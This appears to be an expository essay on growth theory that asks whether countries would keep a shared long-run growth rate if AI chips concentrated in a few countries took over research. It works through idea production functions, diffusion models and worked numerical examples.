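# Shared growth rates and automated research in multi-country models of ideas

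## The question and the concepts it needs

Economists who study long-run growth often treat technology as a stock of ideas that research adds to. In many of their models, ideas cross borders, and countries end up growing at the same rate even though some stay several times richer than others. In most of those models, people do the research. If machines take over much of it, research will depend on AI chips and data centers, most of which are in very few countries. It is unclear whether countries would still end up growing at the same rate.

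### Level gaps and growth-rate divergence

Suppose one country has an income of $40,000 per person and another has $10,000, a ratio of 4 to 1. If both grow at 2% a year for 50 years, they reach about $108,000 and $27,000. The gap grows from $30,000 to about $81,000, but the ratio is still 4. If the richer country instead grows at 4% a year while the poorer one stays at 2%, the ratio reaches about 10.6 after 50 years and about 28 after 100, and it keeps rising.

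A level gap is a constant ratio between countries that grow at the same rate. Growth-rate divergence is a lasting difference in growth rates, which widens the ratio without limit. Neither term indicates whether the poorer country gets poorer, and here it ends up with the same $27,000 in both cases.

Temporary differences in growth cause most of the confusion. Suppose the richer country grows at 4% for ten years and then drops back to 2%. The ratio climbs to about 4.9 and stays there. Economists call this a level effect, and someone watching only those ten years could not tell it from the start of a permanent divergence. Level effects can be large. In a rough accounting, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) attributes more than 80% of US growth since 1950 to changes such as rising education and a rising share of people in research. These changes can't continue forever, so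 in the long run they raise the level of income but not its growth rate.

Most published estimates of AI's economic impact concern levels too. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, after the one in which the industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The estimates it collected range from about 1% to 45% of extra GDP, mostly over ten years. If the richer of the two countries gained the full 45% and the poorer one gained nothing, the ratio would rise from 4 to 5.8 and stop there. A two-percentage-point difference in annual growth would raise the ratio to 5.8 in about 19 years, and the ratio would keep rising. The only collected estimate of growth rates is a 2001 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task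 and the economy grows by 45% a year.

### Ideas that many can use at once

The case for a shared growth rate starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Jones points out that equipping a million workers with computers requires building a million computers, while the code for a spreadsheet program has to be written only once. An earlier article, *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), gives the example of oral rehydration therapy. Minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, keep children with diarrhea from dying of dehydration, and any number of parents can use the recipe without depleting it.

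Romer (1990) uses hard disks in *Endogenous Technological Change* to show how this affects production. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. If it had also doubled the engineering time and got a 30-megabyte drive, twice the inputs would have produced three times the storage, which is an example of what economists call increasing returns to scale.

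Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas but on the number of machines per person, because countries must divide machines among themselves but can all use the same ideas. A single discovery can therefore raise output in every country at once.

Romer distinguished nonrivalry from excludability, which means that an owner can prevent others from using the good. Nonrivalry is a property of the technology, whereas excludability depends partly on the law, so an idea can be both nonrival and excludable. A patent excludes people from some uses of an idea but not others. Nobody may sell the patented widget without permission, but any inventor may read the patent application and learn from it. A patent can therefore stop a foreign factory from making the widget while foreign researchers go on learning from the idea, whereas a well-kept secret prevents both.

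Missing know-how can be as effective a barrier as either. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Moderna refused to share the knowledge behind its mRNA vaccine, Fortune (2022) reported, and the Cape Town company Afrigen developed its own process with support from the World Health Organization. Patents were not the main obstacle at that point. Human Rights Watch (2022) noted that Moderna had committed not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against makers of pandemic vaccines, although campaigners at Médecins Sans Frontières worried that Moderna could decide for itself when the pandemic was over. Afrigen also had the genetic sequence and made a tiny first batch. But its chief told the South African Daily Maverick that it still lacked things like the ratios of the lipids, the mixing conditions and some standard operating procedures. Without help, the company would have to experiment until it got them right.

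Trained people hold this kind of know-how, and people are rival. Romer's example is the ability to add: training a second person costs as much as training the first. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) find a cross-country pattern consistent with this. They estimate that an economy in the lowest productivity group takes about 65 years on average to leave it if its human capital (roughly, its workers' schooling and skills) is below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if it is above. They do not claim that crossing the threshold causes the faster exit. Still, the difference is large enough to justify distinguishing the ideas available to a country from those it can use. Using an idea can also require equipment. A country gains little from a better method for training AI models if it has no chips to run it on.

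### The idea production function

Growth models need a rule for where new ideas come from. The usual rule is that their number depends on how much research goes on and on how far the existing ideas help or hinder the researchers. Economists call the equation for this an idea production function. A standard form, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, uses with slightly different letters, is

dA/dt = ν R^λ A^φ

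Here A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it per year. R is the research input, which consists of human researchers in the older models and also includes machines in the newer ones. The constant ν (nu) sets the overall productivity of research.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how crowding affects research output. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas in a year. If λ = 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as many because some of them duplicate each other's work.

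More of the argument depends on φ (phi), which describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above 0, earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders". If φ is below 0, each new discovery takes more work because the easy ones have already been made. At φ = 0 the two effects cancel.

What matters for growth, though, is the percentage by which A rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives

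growth rate of A = ν R^λ / A^(1−φ)

So long as φ is below 1, a rising A drags the growth rate down, even when past ideas are a help. For some numbers, let technology start out growing at 2% a year, hold research constant, set λ = 1, and wait until A has doubled:

| φ | New ideas per year, compared with the start | Growth rate of A | Research needed to get back to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 2% | the same as before |
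| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 1.4% | 1.4 times as much |
| 0 | the same number | 1% | 2 times as much |
| −2 | a quarter as many | 0.25% | 8 times as much |

The top row is Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant amount of research sustains growth forever. Economists call such growth fully endogenous. This result depends on setting φ at exactly 1, and Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". The assumption has not held up well. If φ were 1, growth should have sped up as the number of researchers multiplied over the twentieth century, but it did not.

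In the other rows growth is semi-endogenous, meaning it lasts only while research inputs keep growing. For the growth rate to hold steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^(1−φ). If R grows at n percent a year, the growth rate of A therefore settles at λn/(1−φ) percent. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, research inputs that grow by 3% a year support technology growth of 1%. The share of people who work in research does not appear in the formula, so raising it lifts the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also finds that saving and research intensity determine levels, while population growth determines the growth rate. It adds that the innovation process can itself make the economy unstable, so a steady path is not guaranteed.

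Jones's 2021 article estimates φ at roughly −2 for the US economy as a whole, assuming λ = 1, and about 0.8 for computer chips. Even for chips, doubling the number of transistors came to take 18 times the research effort it took in the early 1970s. The value of φ affects how long a temporary rise in growth lasts. Suppose a burst of research raises technology growth from its long-run rate of 1% to 2%. By Jones's calculation, growth is halfway back to 1% after 14 years if φ is −2, and after 203 years if φ is 0.8. In the second case, growth falls so slowly that people living through it would find it hard to recognize the change as only a level effect.

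The estimate of −2 for φ comes with two cautions. First, the sign of φ depends on the units of A. If one measures technology by the cube of A, a φ of −2 becomes 0, though nothing real has changed. Whether φ is below 1, which separates semi-endogenous from fully endogenous growth, does not depend on the units. Second, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* discusses work by Fort and coauthors suggesting that researchers' efficiency was not the bottleneck, and it names slower diffusion of ideas between firms as one possible cause. If that is right, an estimate based on productivity figures may partly reflect slow adoption, and ideas may be easier to find than −2 implies.

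### Leaders, followers and research capital

The equation so far has a single A, as if the world were one country. Jones warned in 2004 against applying it to one country at a time, because a country like Taiwan benefits from ideas created all over the world, so the size of its own population is a poor guide to its growth. A model with several countries has to track which countries create ideas and which can use them.

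The leader is the country at the technological frontier. A follower mainly adopts ideas made elsewhere. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) bases its account of poorer economies on this kind of adoption, in which firms behind the frontier can take up its techniques quickly if they have the capacity to absorb them. The follower's relative technology level, a, is its technology divided by the leader's. If a stays at 0.25, there is a level gap, but both countries grow at the same rate. If a keeps shrinking toward zero, their growth rates have diverged. The spillover share, ψ (psi), is the fraction of one country's ideas that another country can use, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

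Even ideas that do spread take time, and diffusion speed measures how fast a follower closes its distance to the frontier. Modelers express it as either a rate or a lag. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses a rate. A country that imports AI technology instead of building its own closes a certain fraction of the remaining distance each year, and the fraction depends on factors such as its openness to trade. At 5% a year, the follower would close half the distance to a stationary frontier in about 14 years. Latham-Proença (2026), in a technical note on catch-up growth after AI, uses a lag, so the non-frontier economies trail the frontier by a fixed number of years. If both countries grow at 2%, the 4 to 1 ratio from the beginning corresponds to a lag of 70 years, since the poorer country now has the income that the richer one had 70 years ago.

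Research capital means machines that do research, chiefly AI chips and the data centers that hold them. Research is automated to the extent that such capital does tasks that human researchers used to do. Unlike an idea, a chip can be in only one place at a time, and it is rival, meaning that computing time taken by one user is unavailable to others. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and estimates, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies held an estimated 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Human researchers have never been spread evenly either, but a country can buy more chips out of its income, while the number of researchers cannot multiply in a few years.

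That last possibility changes how φ affects growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that automated research can offset the diminishing returns to ideas through two feedback loops: progress in one field speeds up research in others, and new ideas raise output, which funds more research. Ideas can spread to other countries, but the extra output may well stay at home and go into more chips there.

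Does automated research concentrated in a few countries end the shared growth rate, and how fast must ideas spread to preserve it? The shared rate counts as preserved even if the gap between countries widens, as long as it eventually stops widening. If the leader pulled ahead from 4 to 1 to 40 to 1 and the ratio then held, the two countries would again grow at the same rate, and a would settle at a very low constant.

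## Why a shared stock of ideas gives countries one growth rate

*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) describes the simplest model with a shared growth rate. Goods, capital and workers don't move between countries, but when a researcher in one country has an idea, all the other countries can use it at once. Researchers everywhere therefore add to a single world stock of ideas, A.

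### What changes growth and what changes levels

If one chooses the units of A so that doubling it doubles income, a country's income per worker is

y = z × A

The factor z covers whatever is specific to the country. In Jones's version, z includes the country's capital relative to its output, its workers' schooling, and the share of workers who make goods rather than do research. It can also include how well the country's policies let firms use what they have.

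The idea production function keeps its form, but R is now the total research effort of all countries, and n is the growth rate of that total. The long-run growth rate of A is therefore still λn/(1−φ). A's growth rate in any year, g = νR^λ/A^(1−φ), settles there because g itself grows at a rate of λn − (1−φ)g a year. With λ = 1, φ = −2 and n = 3%, that rate is 3% − 3g. When g is 2%, it shrinks by 3% a year, so next year it is 1.94%. When g is 0.5%, it rises by 1.5% a year, and it stops changing only when it reaches 1%.

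The ratio of two countries' incomes is z₁A/z₂A = z₁/z₂. As long as z₁ and z₂ stay constant, both countries grow at 1%, however different z₁ and z₂ are.

Savings and skills can still have a large effect on income levels. With Jones's capital share of one third, a country that invests twice as large a share of its output has about 1.4 times the income in the long run. Jones also assumes that a year of schooling raises output per worker by 7%, so ten extra years roughly double it. A country with both advantages would be almost three times as rich as one with neither. To be four times as rich, it would also have to use its capital and workers about 40% more productively, for example through better policy. Each of these changes raises growth temporarily but leaves the long-run rate at 1%.

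In the model, research has the same effect on A wherever it is done. If a country that does a tenth of the world's research doubles its effort, world research rises by 10%. With φ at −2, this eventually raises A by about 3% for every country. The country that did the extra research gains slightly less than the others because it has moved workers out of production.

### Countries that keep their ideas at home

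If no ideas cross borders, each country has its own A, and its own research determines its growth rate. The table shows three such countries at their long-run growth rates, again with λ = 1 and φ = −2.

| Growth of the country's research | Growth of its technology | Technology after 100 years, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.33% | 1.4 times |
| 3% | 1% | 2.7 times |
| 6% | 2% | 7.2 times |

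After a century, the ratio between the fastest-growing and slowest-growing countries has increased more than fivefold, and it keeps increasing. If the three countries pooled their ideas instead, they would all grow at the same rate. That rate would rise slowly toward 2%, because the fastest-growing research effort eventually makes up nearly all of the total. The slowest country's growth rate would rise from 0.33% to almost 2%, even if it did no more research than before.

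The number of human researchers in a country cannot outgrow its population forever, so differences in growth between countries cannot last indefinitely through rising shares of researchers alone. But population growth also differs between countries, and if each country relied only on its own ideas, that would be enough to make their growth rates diverge.

But closed countries don't have to diverge. If research grew at 3% in all of them, they would all grow at 1%, and the size of their research efforts would affect only their levels of technology. With these parameters, technology is proportional to the cube root of research. India has more than 200 times as many people as Singapore, so with the same share of them in research it would have about six times the technology. Yet Singapore is far richer per person. Other differences could explain part of that, but it is hard to reconcile with a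 world in which each country uses only its own ideas. So a shared growth rate is weaker evidence that ideas cross borders than it first appears, but the lack of any obvious advantage for populous countries is useful additional evidence.

### The scale effect

In Romer's 1990 fully endogenous model, λ and φ are both 1, so the growth rate is νR. Closed countries then diverge even if their research efforts never change. If a country with a million researchers grows at 2%, one with 100,000 grows at 0.2%, and the ratio between them grows about sixfold in a century. Romer concluded that integration into world markets raises growth. A large home market like China's or India's is no substitute, because growth depends on the stock of human capital, not population. With too little human capital, a country might not grow at all.

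If the two countries pool their ideas, they share a growth rate here too. They would have 1.1 million researchers between them, and both would grow at 2.2%. Countries that pool their ideas therefore grow at the same rate whether φ is high or low. The value of φ does determine whether extra research anywhere raises everyone's growth permanently or only for a while.

Economists call the link from the amount of research to the growth rate a scale effect. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the data contradict it. Figures from the 2002 article illustrate the mismatch. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of researchers in France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States rose by 4.8% a year, or about eightfold. In Romer's model, that increase would have raised growth from 2% to 16%. US income per person instead grew by 2.2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s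 and by about 1.7% after 1970.

Jones's remedy was to let φ fall below 1, which makes growth semi-endogenous and leaves policy little influence over its long-run rate. However, Jones (1998) notes in *Growth* that because ideas are nonrival, a larger population generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

### Where US growth came from

An eightfold rise in research that leaves growth flat still needs an explanation. Jones gave one in the 2002 article by splitting up the growth of US output per hour, which averaged 2% a year from 1950 to 1993:

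| Source | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.63 | 32% |
| Larger share of workers in research, in the five countries | 0.97 | 49% |
| Growth of the five countries' workforce | 0.32 | 16% |
| More capital relative to output | 0.09 | 4% |
| Workers moving from production to research | −0.01 | −1% |

Of these sources of growth, only workforce growth can continue forever. Growth looked steady because schooling and the share of people in research had both risen at a steady pace for decades.

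The split between lasting and temporary growth depends on λ/(1−φ), the percentage by which a 1% rise in research eventually raises technology. Jones inferred a value of 0.27 for the table. In another version of the exercise, Jones tried values from 0.05 to one third and found that between 3% and 20% of growth could last. The top value, one third, is what λ = 1 and φ = −2 give. At that value, the five countries' workforce growth of 1.2% a year supports long-run growth of 0.4% a year, a fifth of the rate at which the United States had been growing.

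Jones's data are rough. Jones counted researchers in only five countries, because older figures weren't available for others, and treated all researchers as equally good. The official definition counts less than 1% of the workforce as researchers. It requires work at the level of a four-year degree, so Jones suspects that it left out the young Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. The main result is fairly robust to such problems. Even if a quarter of growth came from something outside the model, schooling and the rising share of researchers would still explain at least 60% of growth.

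Jones assumes from the start that countries share one stock of ideas, so the exercise cannot show that they do. It does suggest that similar growth rates in the postwar decades are weak evidence about the long run, since most of the growth in that period may have come from changes that cannot continue forever.

### Trade in goods and flows of ideas

Real countries exchange goods as well as ideas. In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991) studied how each kind of exchange affects growth in two similar, developed economies that start out isolated. They found that the effects depend on which inputs research uses.

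In one model, research uses skilled people and existing knowledge, as in Romer's 1990 model. Suppose two identical countries have invented different machines and begin to trade goods but not ideas. Manufacturers in each country now have twice as many kinds of machine to work with, so skilled people are worth twice as much to them. An inventor can sell a new design in two countries instead of one, which doubles the design's value. Manufacturing and research become more attractive by the same factor, so nobody has a reason to change jobs. Each country has as many researchers as before, and they still know only what their own country has discovered. Trade therefore has a level effect, making both countries richer without changing their growth rates.

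Once the researchers can read each other's work, each builds on twice as much knowledge and produces twice as many designs, so growth would rise from 2% to 4% even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Growth rises above 4% because research now pays better than manufacturing, which draws more people into research.

In the other model, research uses the same inputs as ordinary production (labor, skilled people and machines) in the same proportions, so a new design costs a fixed amount of output. When the two countries start to trade goods, the market for each design doubles but its cost stays the same. Research becomes more profitable and draws in more resources, which raises growth permanently. Letting ideas flow freely as well does not raise growth further, because existing knowledge helps these researchers only through the machines that embody it, and trade already gives them those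 machines.

Both models have the scale effect that Jones objected to. If φ is below 1, opening up to foreign ideas permanently raises the level of income but only temporarily raises growth. The inputs to research still determine whether a country loses more by being cut off from foreign machines or from foreign papers.

Automated research is closer to the model in which research uses ordinary inputs than to Romer's, because chips, like those inputs, can be bought out of growing output, while the number of skilled people in Romer's model stays fixed. Using capital as a research input changes the theory by making the growth of research depend partly on the growth of the economy that pays for it. The resemblance to the ordinary-inputs model is imperfect because AI systems learn from existing knowledge, so access to ideas would presumably still speed up their research, as it does for Romer's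 researchers.

### When using an idea takes research

The models so far assume that a country needs only open borders to benefit from foreign ideas. Howitt (2000), in *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, drops that assumption. In this model, each country makes many products, and improving any of them takes domestic research. When the research succeeds, the product reaches the best technology available anywhere in the world. The further a country is behind that technology, the more it gains from each success.

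Let μ (mu) be the share of a country's products that such successes upgrade each year, and g the growth rate of the frontier. For the moment, let a be the country's technology relative to the frontier, meaning the best technology anywhere, and not relative to the leader's average. It changes each year by

μ(1 − a) − g × a

The term on the left measures how fast the country catches up, and the term on the right measures how fast the frontier moves away. They balance when a = μ/(μ + g), and the country then grows at g. For the United States, Howitt uses a μ of 3.6%, based on how fast companies that do not innovate lose value. With g at 2%, this puts the country at 64% of the frontier. A country with a μ of 0.4% ends up at 17%. It innovates a ninth as often as the United States and its technology is about a quarter as advanced, but it also grows at 2%.

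If that country doubled its μ to 0.8%, its growth would jump from 2% to 4%. But each upgrade would gain it less as it moved closer to the frontier, so growth would fall back to 2%, with the country now at 29% of the frontier. In a closed country, the same change would have raised growth permanently. Howitt shows that, in general, whatever would raise a closed country's growth rate instead raises an open country's relative level, and perhaps slightly raises growth for the whole world. Faster growth at the frontier lowers a for any given μ, so followers match the frontier's growth from further behind.

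The world growth rate in this model is a weighted sum of innovation in all countries. In the special case where only one country's discoveries advance the frontier, that country grows as if it were a closed economy, and the others grow at the same rate. Howitt also avoids Jones's scale effect while keeping growth fully endogenous. A larger population makes more kinds of products, which spreads its research more thinly, so size alone does not speed up growth.

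The shared growth rate does not extend to countries where research is unprofitable because investment is too low or policy too discouraging. In such a country, μ is zero and the value of a falls toward zero. The country does not grow in the long run, even though every idea in the world is open to it.

Klenow and Rodriguez-Clare (2005), in *Externalities and Growth*, reason from the data to the model. Many countries seem to share a long-run growth rate even though they have long invested very different amounts in machines, skills and research. This would be hard to explain if each country relied only on its own ideas, so they conclude that knowledge must cross borders. They combine several earlier models into a hybrid in which capital and skills raise income directly and also increase the resources that go into adopting technology. Because of this second effect, modest barriers to adoption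 can produce income differences about as large as the real ones. In their model, most income above subsistence comes from the international diffusion of knowledge. That result depends heavily on the model, because nobody has observed a modern world without such diffusion.

### If some ideas never cross borders

A fixed delay in using new ideas leaves a gap between countries' levels, but not between their long-run growth rates. Jones got the same long-run result in an earlier version of the 2002 model, in which each person had to learn an idea before using it.

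If some ideas never reach some countries, adding up all countries' research into one R no longer works, because some of that research is useless to some countries. A also no longer cancels from the ratio of two countries' incomes. The formula λn/(1−φ) still gives the growth rate of whatever stock countries do share, but not the growth rate of each country. In Howitt's model, research no longer brings every product up to the world's best technology.

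Romer (1993), in *Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development*, calls a lack of things like factories and roads an object gap, and a lack of the knowledge used to create value an idea gap. Jones's model has no idea gaps. Its countries can differ in machines, schooling and policy, but if those differences stop growing, the ratio between their incomes stops growing too. An idea gap can keep growing for as long as the leading country keeps making discoveries that don't spread to other countries.

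Whether this makes growth rates diverge depends on how well a country can do without the missing ideas. Suppose 20% of an economy relies on fields whose ideas never cross borders. The leader's technology grows at 2% in every field. The follower's grows at 2% in the shared fields but at only 0.33% in the closed ones, where it can use only its own research.

If the output of the different fields adds up, the follower's shared fields eventually account for nearly all of its income. Starting from equal incomes, the follower falls to 80% of the leader's income and stays there, a fairly small gap in level, with both countries growing at 2%.

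If the closed fields always have a 20% weight in income (income is shared technology to the power 0.8 times closed technology to the power 0.2), the follower grows at about 1.67%. The ratio of the leader's income to the follower's never stops rising, but it doubles only about every 210 years, so the divergence could easily go unnoticed in a few decades of data.

If every unit of output needs the closed technology in a fixed proportion, the follower's growth eventually drops to 0.33%, no matter how freely everything else spreads.

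## What changes when capital does the research

If machines do research, economic growth pays for more research, which speeds up growth. A single economy is enough to show how this affects the growth rate.

### The loop from ideas to capital and back

Suppose that output is

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

and that research adds ideas at the rate

dA/dt = A^φ K^β L^λ

K is capital and L is the workforce, which grows at n percent a year. The exponent σ (sigma) measures how strongly ideas raise output. Capital has a weight of α (alpha) in production and β (beta) in research. Each activity gets a fixed share of capital and of the workforce. These shares affect levels but not long-run growth, so the equations leave them out, along with the constant ν.

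If people invest a constant share of output, capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run. Call this rate g_K, and the growth rate of ideas g_A. The production equation then gives

g_K = σg_A + αg_K + (1−α)n

Solving for g_K gives

g_K = n + σg_A/(1−α)

Capital and output per person therefore grow σ/(1−α) times as fast as ideas. The denominator is 1−α because new ideas raise output, some of that output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again.

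For g_A to hold steady, K^β L^λ must grow as fast as A^(1−φ), which means that

βg_K + λn = (1−φ)g_A

Substituting the expression for g_K and solving for g_A gives

g_A = (β+λ)n / (1 − φ − βσ/(1−α))

If capital does no research, β is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one, λn/(1−φ). Research capital adds the last term in the denominator, which makes the denominator smaller and growth faster.

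The size of the effect depends on how much of a gain in ideas comes back as further ideas. A 1% rise in A eventually raises capital by σ/(1−α) percent. That raises research effort by β times as much, and the extra effort eventually raises A by 1/(1−φ) times as much again. The strength of the whole loop is therefore

βσ / ((1−α)(1−φ))

Suppose A is measured in units in which doubling it doubles income, so that σ = 1−α, and that φ = −2, β+λ = 1 and n = 1%. If machines do all the research, the strength of the loop is one third, so each 1% gain in ideas leads to another third of a percent, then a ninth, and so on, for a total of 1.5%. Long-run growth is therefore 0.5%, compared with 0.33% if people do all the research. Population growth still matters because more workers produce more output to spend on machines.

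An increase in growth from 0.33% to 0.5% is small. Over a century, it would make the economy about 18% richer than it would otherwise be. Even this overstates the change, because β is already above zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites US data in which labor accounts for about 70% of R&D spending, which suggests a β of roughly 0.3 today. At that value, the formula gives growth of 0.37% rather than 0.33%.

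Higher values of φ change the picture. The table keeps the other assumptions and shows the long-run growth rate of ideas, which is also that of income per person:

| φ | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| −1 | 0.50% | 0.67% | 1% |
| −0.5 | 0.67% | 1% | 2% |
| 0 | 1% | 2% | no steady rate |
| 0.5 | 2% | no steady rate | no steady rate |

### Where steady growth ends

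The cells without a steady rate have a denominator of zero or less. At zero, the loop has a strength of 1, so each 1% gain in ideas leads to another 1%, without end. With a constant population, growth can then continue forever at a constant rate, as in Romer's model, even though φ is below 1. If the population is growing, the growth rate keeps rising.

When the loop's strength is above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and growth accelerates even if the population is constant. The formula then gives a negative number, which means that the economy has no steady growth rate, not that it shrinks.

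Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) derived this threshold in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and proved that above it, output becomes infinite in a finite time, which they call a singularity. A real economy can't produce infinite output, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the equations stops it. In one of their examples, α, β and φ are all one half, and any σ above one half produces a singularity. Machines would then be doing only half of production and half of research.

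Automating production makes the threshold much easier to reach because α enters through 1/(1−α). The next table holds σ at two thirds and φ at −2, again with β+λ = 1 and n = 1%. It shows the long-run growth of income per person as capital's weight in production rises:

| α | People do the research (β = 0) | Machines do the research (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 1/2 | 0.44% | 0.8% |
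| 2/3 | 0.67% | 2% |
| 3/4 | 0.89% | 8% |
| 7/9 | 1% | no steady rate |

Automating all research adds less than 0.2 percentage points to growth when α is one third, but about 7 points when α is three quarters. A higher α means that machines do more of production, so a shortage of workers limits output less and more of each gain in ideas goes into building more machines.

At α = 1, production needs no workers, so machines can produce more machines without running short of labor. Growth is then possible without new ideas, and any new ideas make it accelerate. This fits the conclusion of Trammell and Korinek's review that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone.

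### Ideas that improve the machines

In the model so far, a better idea affects research by making the economy rich enough to buy more machines. But some ideas also make existing machines better at research. For example, a more efficient AI model lets the same chips do the work of more researchers.

A simple way to include this is to let A multiply the research capital:

dA/dt = A^φ (AK)^β L^λ = A^(φ+β) K^β L^λ

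The exponent on A rises from φ to φ+β. Once φ+β exceeds 1, growth explodes even if the numbers of chips and people never change, because the feedback from A to its own growth doesn't require new saving or investment.

With φ at −2, explosive growth is impossible for any β up to 1. But −2 is an estimate for the whole economy, and Jones's figure for computer chips was about 0.8. At that value, progress in chips would become explosive once β exceeded 0.2, if better chips made research on chips proportionally more productive. The rest of the economy would gain only to the extent that it could use the better chips.

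This difference between fields helps explain why some forecasts are so much more dramatic than 0.5% growth. Davidson and colleagues model several research fields that can speed each other up. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the tasks in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. An average φ for the economy can hide a field where ideas are easy enough to find to start this process.

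Nobody knows how strong each of these loops is. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective odds that each could sustain accelerating progress alone: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. Chip production is closest to the loop through K, since it depends on investment. It is also the slowest to start, because it requires building factories.

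### Weak links

All these equations optimistically assume that adding 1% more machines raises research effort by β percent, however scarce people become relative to machines. This means the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and it rises as they become easier to swap.

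Aghion and colleagues show that when machines take over some research tasks and people still do the rest, the effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If the elasticity is 1, this automation permanently raises growth. If it is below 1, the human tasks become the bottleneck, and the long-run growth rate stays the same for any φ below 1. If it is above 1, people aren't essential to research, and accumulating machines is enough for explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even without further automation.

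The historical evidence suggests that the elasticity of substitution between tasks in the whole economy is below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of tasks that machines do in US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. With an elasticity of 1 and equally important tasks, capital's share of income would have risen just as much, but it rose only from 35% to 42%. Similarly, computing power multiplied after 2000, yet the share of income going to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3%, as computing became very cheap and people spent their money on what was still scarce.

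Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, the average in a review of many estimates for capital and labor. They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for today and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1%. If the tasks were all the cognitive work that someone could do remotely, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19%.

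The second result is very sensitive to the elasticity. Output rises by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, more than triples at 0.75, and has no limit at 1. The calculation also leaves out the new ideas that cheap cognitive work could produce, which could improve the remaining tasks.

Their full model includes that effect. Research uses ordinary output, so automating production also automates research, and both become more automated as ideas accumulate. They run one version in which machines improve relative to people by 3.6% a year, the pace of US private business since 1950, and another in which machines improve by 9.5% a year, the pace of the computer industry.

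In the slower version, economic growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the faster one, it passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in both versions eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

One version explodes even though both use a φ of −2, because ideas in the model make machines much more productive, which has the same effect as a larger σ in the derivation above. The model's measure of the loop's strength is 0.95 in the slower version and 2.06 in the faster one. φ alone therefore doesn't determine whether growth will explode, since the loop can still be strong when ideas are hard to find if each one greatly improves the machines. Even at 0.95, long-run growth is 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that incomes in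 2060 are only 13% above their old trend.

The least certain input is the pace of past automation. ChatGPT listed the tasks in each industry and estimated when machines took them over. If the true pace was half as fast as estimated, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1% in private business.

### Whether bottlenecks hold

Critics of the weak-link argument mostly accept that bottlenecks exist but dispute how long they will last. Even in Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once machines can do every task. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains will come late because most of the weak links must be removed first. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

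The Bayesian Investor blog's reply to Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts that those last tasks will be automated much sooner and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040, about three times the rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster version. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances quickly enough.

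In one of Aghion and colleagues' models, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks every year. The bottleneck from these tasks keeps shrinking but never disappears, and the same number of people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3 and φ at 0.5, automating 0.7% of the remaining tasks each year supports 2% growth forever, with no increase in the number of researchers.

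With φ at −2, the same process achieves much less because ideas raise output too slowly to supply machines as fast as newly automated tasks require them, and machines become the bottleneck. If the workforce grows at 1% a year, growth can't exceed 0.5%, however quickly machines take over people's tasks. The first table shows the same limit for fully automated research. The limit holds unless ideas also improve the machines.

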